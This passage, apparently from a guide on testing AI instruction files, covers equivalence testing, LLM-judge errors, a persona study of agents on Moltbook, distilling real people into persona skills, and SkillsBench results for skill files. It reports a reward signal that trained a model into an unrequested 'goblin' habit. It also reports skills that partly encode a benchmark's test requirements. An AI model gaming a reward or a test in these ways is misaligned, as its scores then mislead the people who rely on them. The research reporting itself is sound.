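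### Showing that a file has no effect

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none. Suppose the nephew had used 40 messages, and three had improved and two had got worse. The gain would be 2.5 percentage points, which is nowhere near significant. But the 90% interval would run from about −7 to 12 points, so the file could be useless or quite effective.

A tester who wants to claim that a file does nothing needs an equivalence test. The tester first fixes a margin, the largest effect too small to matter, say five points either way. The claim holds only if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one against an effect above the margin and one against an effect below it. *WitnessGym* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, states that an interval which only includes "no effect"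 is not enough. If 11 of 200 messages come out better with the file and 9 come out worse, the interval is about −2.7 to 4.7 points, and the nephew could say that the file has no effect larger than five points.

Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring by language models, made 15 comparisons between conditions with 530 dialogues each. All 15 were equivalent with a margin of ten points, but only three were with a margin of five. Khatri could rule out effects of project rule files of ten points or more for Claude Code and 15 or more for Codex, but he warns that so few tasks can't support a firm claim of equivalence.

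Readers can sometimes run an equivalence test themselves from a published interval. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used advice about office supplies as its control text. The real skills scored 0.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.4. That interval and the narrower 90% interval used in equivalence testing both fall within five points of zero, so a reader who had set a five-point margin in advance would have counted the skills as equivalent to the office-supply advice.

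### Normalised gain

A rise from 50% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the second removes nearly all the remaining failures. Normalised gain expresses this:

g = (with − without) / (100 − without)

The first rise gives 9/50, or 18%, and the second 9/10, or 90%. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for skill files, and the two can rank systems differently. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.5 rose 15.8 points, from 51.5% to 67.3%, for a g of 32.6%. MiniMax M2.7 gained slightly more, 16.8 points, but its g was only 20.5% because it started lower, at 18.1%.

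A rise from 98% to 99% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a g of 50%, so a reader who sees only g cannot tell them apart. The first may be two lucky items in 200. A fall of ten points gives −100% if it starts at 90%, but −20% if it starts at 50%. g also doesn't show how many replies the file broke. The nephew's 18% would be the same if the file had fixed 18 replies and broken none. Reporting the raw pass rates and the number of changes in each direction avoids all these problems and takes up very little room.

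### Rule checkers and LLM judges

All these calculations depend on the replies being marked correctly. A rule checker, a small program that counts sentences or looks for a forbidden word, gives the same result every time and suits a line like "Answer in three sentences or fewer". It can't judge dry humour, and it can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. *MisconceptDialogue* scored the same 2,250 dialogues with a strict matching rule and with an LLM judge. The judge passed 949 dialogues that the rule failed, and failed 67 that the rule passed. The measured success rate was therefore 39 percentage points higher with the judge, a larger difference than most instruction files could be expected to produce.

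Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a score. In their example the judge passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones. If the true share of good answers is t, the judge reports on average

0.9t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.6t

The corrected score is the judge's score minus 0.3, all divided by 0.6. In the worked example, a true rise from 50% to 59% would appear in this judge's scores as a rise from 60% to about 65%, so a gain of nine points would look like a gain of just over five.

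The problem is worse if the file changes the judge's error rates. Suppose a persona makes wrong answers sound more authoritative, so the judge passes 40% of them instead of 30%. If half the answers are right in both conditions, the score rises from 60% to 65% even though the answers are no more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates for both systems in a comparison.

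İşcan observed something similar. His judge was highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.959 out of 1, but it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only the Popperian labels.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, on about 541,000 judgments. On a common set of paired answers, the best judges agreed with people about 85% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.48. The correction for chance may not explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70, and the 85% leaves out pairs that people had scored as ties. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but clearly favoured answers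 in one position.

Newer judges are better in some respects. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict, and only a slight overall preference for one position in MiniMax M2.7. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the same model changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Both findings can be true, because the test sets differ and changes in opposite directions cancel out in an overall preference. The usual precaution is to judge every pair in both orders, as *mimeo* (2026) did in its study of skills compiled from experts' public writings.

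Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Those ten are therefore worth about 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only when the shared errors were ignored.

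Ji and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most. Three people scored 100 of the pairs without knowing which answer was written with the persona, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers then had Gemini, GPT and Claude rescore 200 pairs. The gains in expert depth remained, but the effect on factual correctness changed sign depending on the judge. A program had checked whether the answers followed constraints, so the loss there did not depend on a judge.

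For a small project, the most useful check is to mark some replies by hand and compare those marks with the judge's. Lee and colleagues estimate that, with their example judge and a reported score of 30%, it takes about 200 hand-marked answers to narrow the 95% interval for the corrected score to less than ten points. The nephew has only 400 replies, so he might as well mark them all himself, preferably without knowing which came from Wren.

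## Voice, style and imitation of a person

The nephew would probably recognise Wren's replies within a line or two, even with the labels hidden. An instruction file changes wording, length and tone most readily, and readers notice these first. In a week-long field test on a public website, one persona file of about 20 lines cut an agent's average message to nine words, and another raised it to 261.

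### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch. A timer started a session about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent. In each session, the agent read the newest posts, commented on a few, voted, and wrote its own post if it had something to say.

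The control agent used OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and AGENTS.md and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents differed from it only in SOUL.md. Oracle was cryptic and calm, Explainer was a warm teacher who unpacked every idea, Contrarian looked for the blind spot in popular opinions, and Mirror matched the tone of whoever it was talking to. Four more agents kept the default files but ran on other models. The last four had extra rules in AGENTS.md that made them either free to act or cautious, and either allowed or forbade them to keep a memory.

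In the table, a message is a post or a comment, and questions and contradiction phrases are counts per 100 sentences.

| Agent | What the researchers changed | Words per message | Questions | Contradiction phrases | Communities joined in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | SOUL.md | 9.3 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | SOUL.md | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
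| Contrarian | SOUL.md | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | SOUL.md | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | AGENTS.md: free, memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | AGENTS.md: free, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
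| Sentinel | AGENTS.md: cautious, memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | AGENTS.md: cautious, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

Explainer's messages were 28 times as long as Oracle's. Among the five models running the default files, the longest average was only 2.3 times the shortest. Contrarian used three times as many contradiction phrases as the control, while the most argumentative model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used about twice as many. The rules in AGENTS.md hardly affected message length, except Drifter's.

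### Is the persona file the strongest lever?

Wilson and colleagues write in the body of their paper that no layer of the configuration dominates universally, and their numbers fit this better than their abstract's claim that personality specification is "the dominant behavioral lever".

The 28-fold range depends on Oracle. Without it, the longest persona average is 3.1 times the shortest, not far above the figure for models. Oracle's results also follow almost directly from its file, which includes the lines "One precise sentence beats a paragraph" and "Never ask questions". Oracle wrote about a sentence at a time and asked no questions, which shows that Gemini could follow both instructions for a week among strangers' posts. But the range provides little evidence of how strong persona files are compared with models, because it depends on how extreme the files are. A file that demanded a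 thousand words per comment could have made it wider.

Where the files described a character and left the model to work out the details, the results were less consistent. Explainer's file describes it as never done explaining until it has checked for understanding, which should lead to questions, yet Explainer asked slightly fewer than the control. Contrarian's file calls for intellectual confidence, but Contrarian used hedging phrases such as "perhaps" and "might" at 3.6 times the control's rate. Placement or emphasis may matter too. For Ghost and Sentinel, a line near the end of a very long AGENTS.md file called for short, measured responses, but Ghost still wrote slightly more per message than the control.

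The sessions also opened differently. The control and the four persona agents were told at the start of every session to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". The agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform, and the AGENTS.md group was told to engage according to its operational rules. The persona agents were therefore reminded of their persona every 20 minutes. Few owners of a SOUL.md would think to do this, and it makes the study a poor guide to whether a voice fades when nobody mentions it. The difference may also have affected the baseline. All four agents with extra rules used fewer contradiction phrases than the control, including the two whose rules encouraged them to take positions. The default SOUL.md encourages the agent to have opinions and to disagree, and of these five agents, only the control was pointed to it by its opening instruction.

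Each condition had a single agent, and its 400 sessions were not independent, because earlier posts stayed in its context or in a summary of it. There was no second control agent, so we can't tell how much two identical agents would have diverged in a week. Maverick asked more than three times as many questions as the other agents with extra rules. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to freedom combined with memory, but a single lively thread might also explain it.

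Word counts are exact. The contradiction score is cruder because it counts phrases from a list that includes "but", "however" and "actually", so "a small but useful tool" would raise it. The number of communities agents took part in varied more across models (one to eight) than across personas (four to nine), although Wilson and colleagues write that the model had surprisingly little effect on where agents took part.

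The personas all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so we don't know whether Claude Opus 4.7 would also have written nine words as Oracle. The study supports a narrower claim than its headline, but one still useful to someone writing a SOUL.md. A file that asks for an extreme length or a combative manner can produce it, and can change length and combativeness more than switching models does. The study doesn't show whether Contrarian would object to a bad plan when it had an actual decision to make.

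### Files distilled from a real person

Oracle is invented, but people also make persona files of real colleagues, relatives and celebrities, which they call distilling. A language model reads someone's messages and documents and writes down, as rules and examples, how that person works and talks. The result is a text file that anyone can open, correct or delete.

A tool for creating skill files that imitate a person became a craze in China in spring 2026. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, built it on a whim in under four hours, according to Jiang's *South China Morning Post* article *Colleague Skill*. On GitHub, Zhou recommended it for when a colleague quits and leaves behind a mountain of neglected documents, and promised "cyber-immortality". The project spread as a meme among young workers who already feared losing their jobs to AI.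 People uploaded skills that supposedly captured Steve Jobs, the Buddha and ordinary office staff.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller system. It imports records from Slack, WeChat and the Chinese office platforms Feishu and DingTalk, along with emails, PDFs and screenshots. The system uses one set of prompts to extract how the person works, such as their procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and saves this as work.md. It uses another set to extract how the person expresses themselves and deals with others, and saves this as persona.md. It then joins the two as parts A and B of a single SKILL.md. It also saves each part as a separate skill, so a team could load a departed engineer's code-review checklist without copying her tone.

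The user can correct the result in plain language. Suppose the baker has distilled her retired business partner, and the skill offers a regular customer a discount. She objects that he would never do that. For a correction to his manner, the system stores a record with three fields:

```
scene:    a regular customer asks for a discount
wrong:    "Of course, ten per cent off."
correct:  "The price is the price. Have a coffee."
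```

It archives the old version, regenerates the files and can restore the old version if the correction turns out to be a mistake. Each correction makes the skill more like the partner as the baker remembers him. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode the editor's bias.

On 28 May 2026, the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors, and its GitHub page had about 18,500 stars. Zhou and colleagues treat these figures only as signs of distribution, and do not claim that a generated skill faithfully reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. Testing either claim would require studies of people and tasks, for example of whether a skill modelled on a colleague catches the same problems in code as the colleague would.

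### How much of the person gets through

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, tested part of this in August with a benchmark called AntiSkillBench. They created 50 simulated users, each with demographic details, a background, a personality and a communication style. A language model wrote 50 short dialogues between each user and an assistant. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then turned the dialogues into persona skills by three methods: a direct one-step summary, a three-stage procedure, and an adaptation of the persona half of COLLEAGUE.SKILL. Finally, each model ran as an agent with the skills it had written.

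The researchers measured three things. Coverage is the share of the user's properties that an LLM judge could find in the skill file. Question accuracy is the share of direct questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. The third measure, VocabGain, concerns imitation. It counts how many of the user's characteristic expressions turn up in the agent's writing and compares the result with two other agents, one with no persona and one that has the user's full profile:

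VocabGain = (skill − no persona) / (full profile − no persona)

If the agent with no persona uses 10% of the expressions, the agent with the full profile 50% and the agent with the skill 45%, VocabGain is 35/40, or 87.5%. A negative score means the writing was less like the user's with the skill than with no persona. The results below are for GPT-5.4, in percent.

| What the measure covers | Method | Coverage | Question accuracy | VocabGain |
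|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Direct | 2.4 | 29.4 | 6.9 |
| Demographics | COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 4.8 | 22.1 | −1.4 |
| Background | Direct | 58.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |
| Background | COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 20.5 | 37.1 | 22.6 |
| Personality | Direct | 75.7 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| Personality | COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 71.0 | 47.1 | 71.9 |
| Communication | Direct | 92.0 | 75.5 | 87.3 |
| Communication | COLLEAGUE.SKILL | 88.0 | 73.5 | 42.0 |

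The models imitated communication style best on almost every measure except the one in the last column, where COLLEAGUE.SKILL did better on expressions tied to personality and much worse on those tied to communication. Xiang and colleagues describe its method as organising a person's language around traits and patterns of reasoning, so it probably loses some of the actual phrasing. Imitation also depended on the model. With the direct method, VocabGain for communication was 87% for GPT-5.4, 48% for Gemini and 45% for Claude Haiku.

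Private facts also leaked, though less reliably. With GPT-5.4, the three-stage procedure leaked the most, and the agent correctly answered 32.6% of questions about demographics and 49.1% of those about education, work and experience. Some correct answers must be inferences or lucky guesses, because the direct method's file contained only 2.4% of the demographic properties, yet the agent still answered 29.4% of the demographic questions correctly. A correct inference about age or birthplace is hardly better than a leak for the person whose chats were used.

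Xiang and colleagues tried a defence that also tests imitation. They planted an odd verbal habit in the dialogues, such as adding a short mood tag in brackets whenever someone asked for a fact to be checked. After direct distillation, every skill file contained the habit, and the agents produced it in 46% of the situations that called for it. With COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the habit appeared in 40% of the files and in none of the agents' replies. In another defence, a program rewrote the user's messages in neutral phrasing before the assistant saw them. This hid how the user talked much better than it hid their personality. Under direct distillation, VocabGain for communication fell from 87.3% to 6.5%, while coverage of personality fell only from 75.7% to 70.0%.

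These users were easier to imitate than real people would be. A model had written their dialogues under instructions to make each user's traits visible in both topic and phrasing, and a second model only had to identify those traits. The top of the VocabGain scale is also set by an agent working from a profile, so a score of 87% means 87% of the way to another imitation, not to a person's own writing. A friend who knows how the person writes might give a much lower score.

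A distilled file also depends heavily on the records used to make it. *CounterPersona* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2027) tested a way for people to protect themselves when an employer already holds their old messages. A language model estimates the person's position on 16 traits, such as politeness and orderliness, reverses them all, and writes new messages that naturally show the reversed traits. These messages make up about a fifth of the enlarged archive. Three LLM judges compared the skills distilled before and after the messages were added, scoring the difference from 0 to 100. For ten fictional people in a set of chat dialogues, the difference averaged 64.2, compared with 23.6 when the added text was ordinary conversation. For ten employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails became public, it averaged 43.5, compared with 20.1 for ordinary new emails.

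The archives were small, with only ten emails per Enron employee. Someone with 10,000 old emails would need to write about 2,500 new ones to reach the same share, all in a character opposite to their own. Wang and colleagues also compared the skill files with each other and did not measure how agents behaved when using them. Still, even ordinary new messages noticeably changed the file, so two files distilled from the same person's messages in different months could easily describe that person differently.

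### Verbal habits that come from training

A file has less control over style where training has given the model a strong habit. For example, after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, usually as a metaphor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

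The part of Nerdy's system prompt that OpenAI published asks for playful language but doesn't mention goblins. The model learned to mention them in training. OpenAI had taught it this personality using a reward signal, an automatic score that the model is trained to raise. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than answers to the same problem without those words. As the words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without it. So a persona prompt can bring out a habit that it doesn't mention, and training on that persona can spread the habit to answers for people who never chose the persona.

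OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI added a written instruction, which Willison quoted from the published base instructions in April: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless the query clearly calls for it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the line appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI gives no figures for how well it worked, but provides a command that starts Codex without the line for users who want the creatures back. The tendency was evidently still in the weights.

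*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, measured how often twelve models used em dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing, in essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words when the request said nothing about style, 9.1 when it asked for plain prose without Markdown, and 3.9 when it explicitly banned em dashes. DeepSeek V3 went from 7.0 with no instruction to 1.6 under the ban. Meta's Llama models used none in any condition. Training seems to account for that too, since the version of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training used 0.5 per 1,000 words and the finished version used none.

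The ban therefore removed nearly two-thirds of GPT-4.1's em dashes and brought its rate close to the average of 3.2 that Freeburg counted in eight published human essays. That is enough for an author who wants fewer dashes, but an author who wants none could easily miss the remaining ones in testing. If the dashes were spread evenly, a 40-word reply from Wren would contain one about one time in three without the ban and one time in seven with it, so a handful of test messages could easily contain none. The experiment used only ten essays per model in each condition, and the ban was part of the user's request. The same words might have worked better in a system prompt.

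ChatGPT's history suggests that where an instruction is placed matters, and that the model's training matters even more. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes after users had told it to stop. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a ban in a user's custom instructions now worked. A ban typed into the chat might still fail, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. Users who already had "no em dashes" in their custom instructions would have seen the line start working that month without any change to its wording.

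## Skill files: when written procedures raise task success

People usually write a skill file to give a model a procedure it lacks, such as how to estimate flood risk or build a pivot table. This differs from a style rule such as a ban on em dashes, which the model can already follow without being taught how. Skills are also easier to test than voices, because a program can often check the finished work. In one large benchmark, good skills raised the average share of tasks that agents completed from 33.9% to 50.5%. Those agents were given suitable skills, though, and in another study most of the gain disappeared when agents had to find skills themselves.

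### From the description to the finished task

At the start of a session, the model has only a skill's name and description. It must complete four steps before the skill can improve the work, and it can fail at any of them. The examples use the baker's allergen-label skill.

| Step | How it can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the description fits the request | The model overlooks the skill or picks an unsuitable one | The baker asks for a "sticker" for the tart, and the model doesn't connect this with labels |
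| Load the body | The model never opens the file, or skips a document it points to | The model assumes it can write a label without help |
| Decide which parts apply | The model treats an optional step as required, or leaves out a required one | The baker wants only a list of allergens and gets a whole label |
| Adapt those parts to the case | The model copies a step whose assumptions don't hold | The baker sells a sorbet from a nut-free supplier, and the label still mentions a kitchen that handles nuts |

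The first two steps often fail in some systems and almost never in others. In SkillsBench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 opened one of the task's skills in 99.2% of its runs in Codex, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so in 46.4% of its runs in OpenHands.

The last two steps are harder to observe, because someone has to read what the agent did. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 528 sets of three runs, each set at a single task. One run had no help, one had cleaned-up records of earlier attempts, and one had a skill that a model had written from the same records. The comparing model concluded that the agent had misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance in 10.0% of the runs that had one.

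When a skill helped, it mostly gave the agent a procedure covering which setup steps to run, which tools to use and what to check. According to the judge, this happened in 65.7% of the runs with a skill, while the skill supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5%. Failures to set up the software fell from 5.3% of runs without help to 0.2% with a skill, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying method hardly changed, going from 8.3% to 7.4%.

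Skills can probably teach more than the 4.5% suggests. These skills came from agents' own attempts, so they could contain few facts that an agent hadn't already found. A skill written by a hydrologist or an accountant could contain many more such facts.

### What SkillsBench measured

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, from natural science to office work. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with one or more curated skills, but the request includes no instruction about which to use. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, each time in a fresh copy of the same computer environment. A program then tested each result.

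All 18 combinations did better with skills. Gains averaged 16.6 points and ranged from 4.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands. Earlier versions of the benchmark had different numbers of tasks and produced different results, so figures quoted elsewhere often differ from these.

One of the largest gains came on a task that involved identifying which river stations in the United States are at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses, Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for fitting it, 68.5% passed. On a task about hedge funds' regulatory filings, the pass rate rose from zero to 68.5% with a skill that explained how to find the filings and read their format.

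The gain also depended on the harness. With the same skills and tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. A skill that works well for its author can therefore be less useful to someone who runs the same model in other software.

A user who installs a skill from the internet should expect a smaller gain than the 16.6-point average Li and colleagues reported. They rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the tasks were chosen partly because skills help with them. They also took skills from the top quarter by their own quality score. These skills averaged 10.1 points out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They did not test a control text of equal length, although extra text alone is unlikely to produce a gain of this size.

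Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, object that some of the skills come close to giving the solution. Their example is another flood task, in which the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded. Its three skills contain the service to call for water levels, the exact web address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues forbid answers in skills and screen for them, but they credit the gains on the ten most improved tasks partly to skills that state the exact file format the test checks. Such detail is useful to an agent and normal in a workplace procedure, but it means that some of the gain comes from knowing the test's requirements.

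### Short skills and exhaustive ones

Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md text.

| Length of the skill text | Gain in points | Change in pass rate with skills | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 | from 37.6% to 56.6% | 22 |
| Standard | 21.5 | from 19.8% to 41.2% | 22 |
| Detailed | 14.5 | from 39.3% to 53.8% | 38 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 | from 39.3% to 40.0% | 5 |

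The gains followed a similar pattern as the number of skills increased. Success rose by 18.0 points on tasks with one skill and 19.0 points on tasks with two or three, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. Li and colleagues conclude that focused guidance works better than exhaustive documentation.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. The exhaustive group contains only five tasks. The groups also contain different tasks, and nobody shortened a long skill and reran it on the same task. People may write longer skills for jobs that are harder to explain, so some of the difference could come from the difficulty of the job. A stronger reason to avoid very long skills is that their text takes up context for the rest of the session.

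### Skills written by models

A model can write a SKILL.md in a minute. Li and colleagues tested whether agents could prepare their own skills, using three combinations of model and harness. In one session, the agent received Anthropic's skill for writing skills and an instruction to write skills for the task without solving it. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

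All three combinations did worse than with no skills. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 in Codex lost 11.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI lost 11.5. The curated skills had raised the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

Some of the self-written skills contained errors presented as fact. One gave the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both solvers that Li and colleagues examined ran the script without questioning it, and their answers for the object's mass were off by a factor of about a thousand. The test's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, which shows how hard it can be to identify the correct procedure. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one environment, writing the skill sometimes used up the run before the solver had produced anything.

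Li and colleagues also report that in 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the model never read the self-written skills. An unread skill should leave the score roughly where it was, so this can't explain a loss of 11 points, and most of the loss in those two harnesses remains unexplained.

Jiang and colleagues got much better results from model-written skills because they gave the model earlier attempts at each task to learn from. They collected five attempts per task, labelled as successes or failures, and had a model turn them into a skill. They tested this with Codex and Gemini CLI on three benchmarks. Skills written from five successful attempts raised the pass rate in all six combinations of agent and benchmark, by 10.8 to 29.2 points, while skills written from five failed attempts lowered it in all six, by 2.3 to 10.9 points.

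With a skill written from three successful and two failed attempts, Gemini passed 74.6% of runs on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 if the attempts were labelled as successes or failures for the writer, and 40.0% if they weren't. Without any skill, it passed 50.0%.

Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested each skill on the task it came from, so a skill based on successful attempts may have contained much of the solution. Their large gains are therefore a poor guide to how well such a skill works on a slightly different task. Even so, the two studies' results are consistent. A model that writes a skill before doing the task can only write down what it already believes, including its mistakes, while a model that has succeeded can record a method that worked.

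### When agents have to find the skill themselves

Liu and colleagues made the search for skills more realistic in stages. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories and ran three models on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with each model in a harness suited to it. At first the agents had the curated skills and were told to load them all. Next they chose which skills to load. Then they had to search the public collection, first with the curated skills mixed in and then without them. The table shows pass rates in percent.

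| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an instruction to load them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Curated skills, loading left to the agent | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 |
| A search that included the curated skills | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 |
| A search of public skills only | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| No skills | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |

Curated skills raised Claude's score by 15.8 points, but public skills alone raised it by only 3.0. Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower with public skills alone than with no skills. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, but chance explains it equally well, since the differences amount to about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen. The evidence that nearly all the benefit disappeared is much stronger than the evidence of any harm.

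The gain shrank at each stage for a different reason. When Claude could choose, it loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs. Li and colleagues write that discovering skills is usually not the bottleneck, but telling the models to load them raised Claude's score by 4 points and Qwen's by nearly 10. Kimi's score did not rise, since it already opened skills in 86% of runs. Adding similar-looking skills to the curated ones cut Claude's score further, to 43.5%. In the search stage, the best method put 65.5% of the right skills among its first five results, so agents never saw about a third of them. With public skills only, Claude opened a skill in 16% of runs, which helps explain why its score was close to its score without skills.

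By contrast, when Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the pass rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%, even though the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Related skills may have helped nearly as much as the intended ones. The skills may also have contributed little however many were available, in which case opening the wrong ones would make little difference.

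Searching worked somewhat better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed with skills in mind. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.7% without skills and 61.4% with skills it found in the public collection. Its score rose to 65.5% when it first attempted the task, judged which skills had been useful, and rewrote them into new ones for that task. With the same method, Kimi rose from 46.6% to 56.2% and Qwen from 44.7% to 49.1%.

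Some of this gain may come from the trial attempt, since an agent that has tried a task before should do better the second time even without a skill. Rewriting also needed suitable skills to work from. It raised Claude's score on SkillsBench from 40.1% to 48.2% when the search included the curated skills, but made no real difference when it didn't (38.4% before, 37.9% after).

### The quality of public skill files

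Many skill files in public collections are badly packaged. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 31 automatic checks on 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found at least one defect in 91.8% of them. Two-thirds had a problem in the information that agents use to choose a skill, most often a description that doesn't say when to use the skill.

That headline figure includes trivial faults as well as serious ones. The second most common defect, found in 44.3% of files, was a heading that repeats the skill's name. Defective descriptions made skills slightly harder to find. In a simple keyword search, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description was sound and 82.6% if it was defective. The gap might be larger or smaller for an agent that reads descriptions for meaning.

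Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, turned authoring advice from 29 online sources into 26 rules and found that over 99% of 238 popular skills broke at least one. With so many rules, this is little evidence of whether the skills work. They also found that the faults rarely disappear in later versions, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a skill's author to improve it.

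None of these checks shows whether a procedure is correct. A tidy file with a precise description can still contain bad instructions, and an agent is more likely to open it than a file with a vague description.

### How skills do harm

Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. After comparing runs with and without the skills, Li and colleagues describe three patterns:

- The skill prescribes a heavy procedure where a simple one would do. On a task about adaptive cruise control, for example, agents turned to more elaborate optimisation and had less chance of reaching a valid answer.
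- A general recipe displaces a better method that the model would have used by default. This happened when agents scheduled blocks of exams and when they translated Python code into Scala.
- The skill sends the agent to a tool or framework that it can't debug. On a task about detecting stolen data in network traffic, agents got stuck before they had a correct result.

The drops were small. Each task had 54 runs in each condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, means four fewer passes, and the drop for the Scala task means one. Several drops of this size could occur by chance among 87 tasks. The patterns plausibly explain what happened in particular runs, but we can't tell from these numbers how often each occurs.

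Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked directly for harm from skills. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on tasks from an earlier, 84-task version of SkillsBench and from a similar benchmark for software engineering. Besides the curated skill, they offered up to five public skills with similar descriptions, one at a time. They counted a failure as skill-induced if the agent failed with one skill but passed the same task with another skill or with none. After discarding doubtful cases and duplicates, they sorted the remaining 125 failures by cause.

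| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent put the result in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent used or created a software environment that didn't match the test's | 13 |
| The agent spent so long on the procedure that it didn't finish | 4 |
| The skill's description misled the agent about when to use it | 2 |

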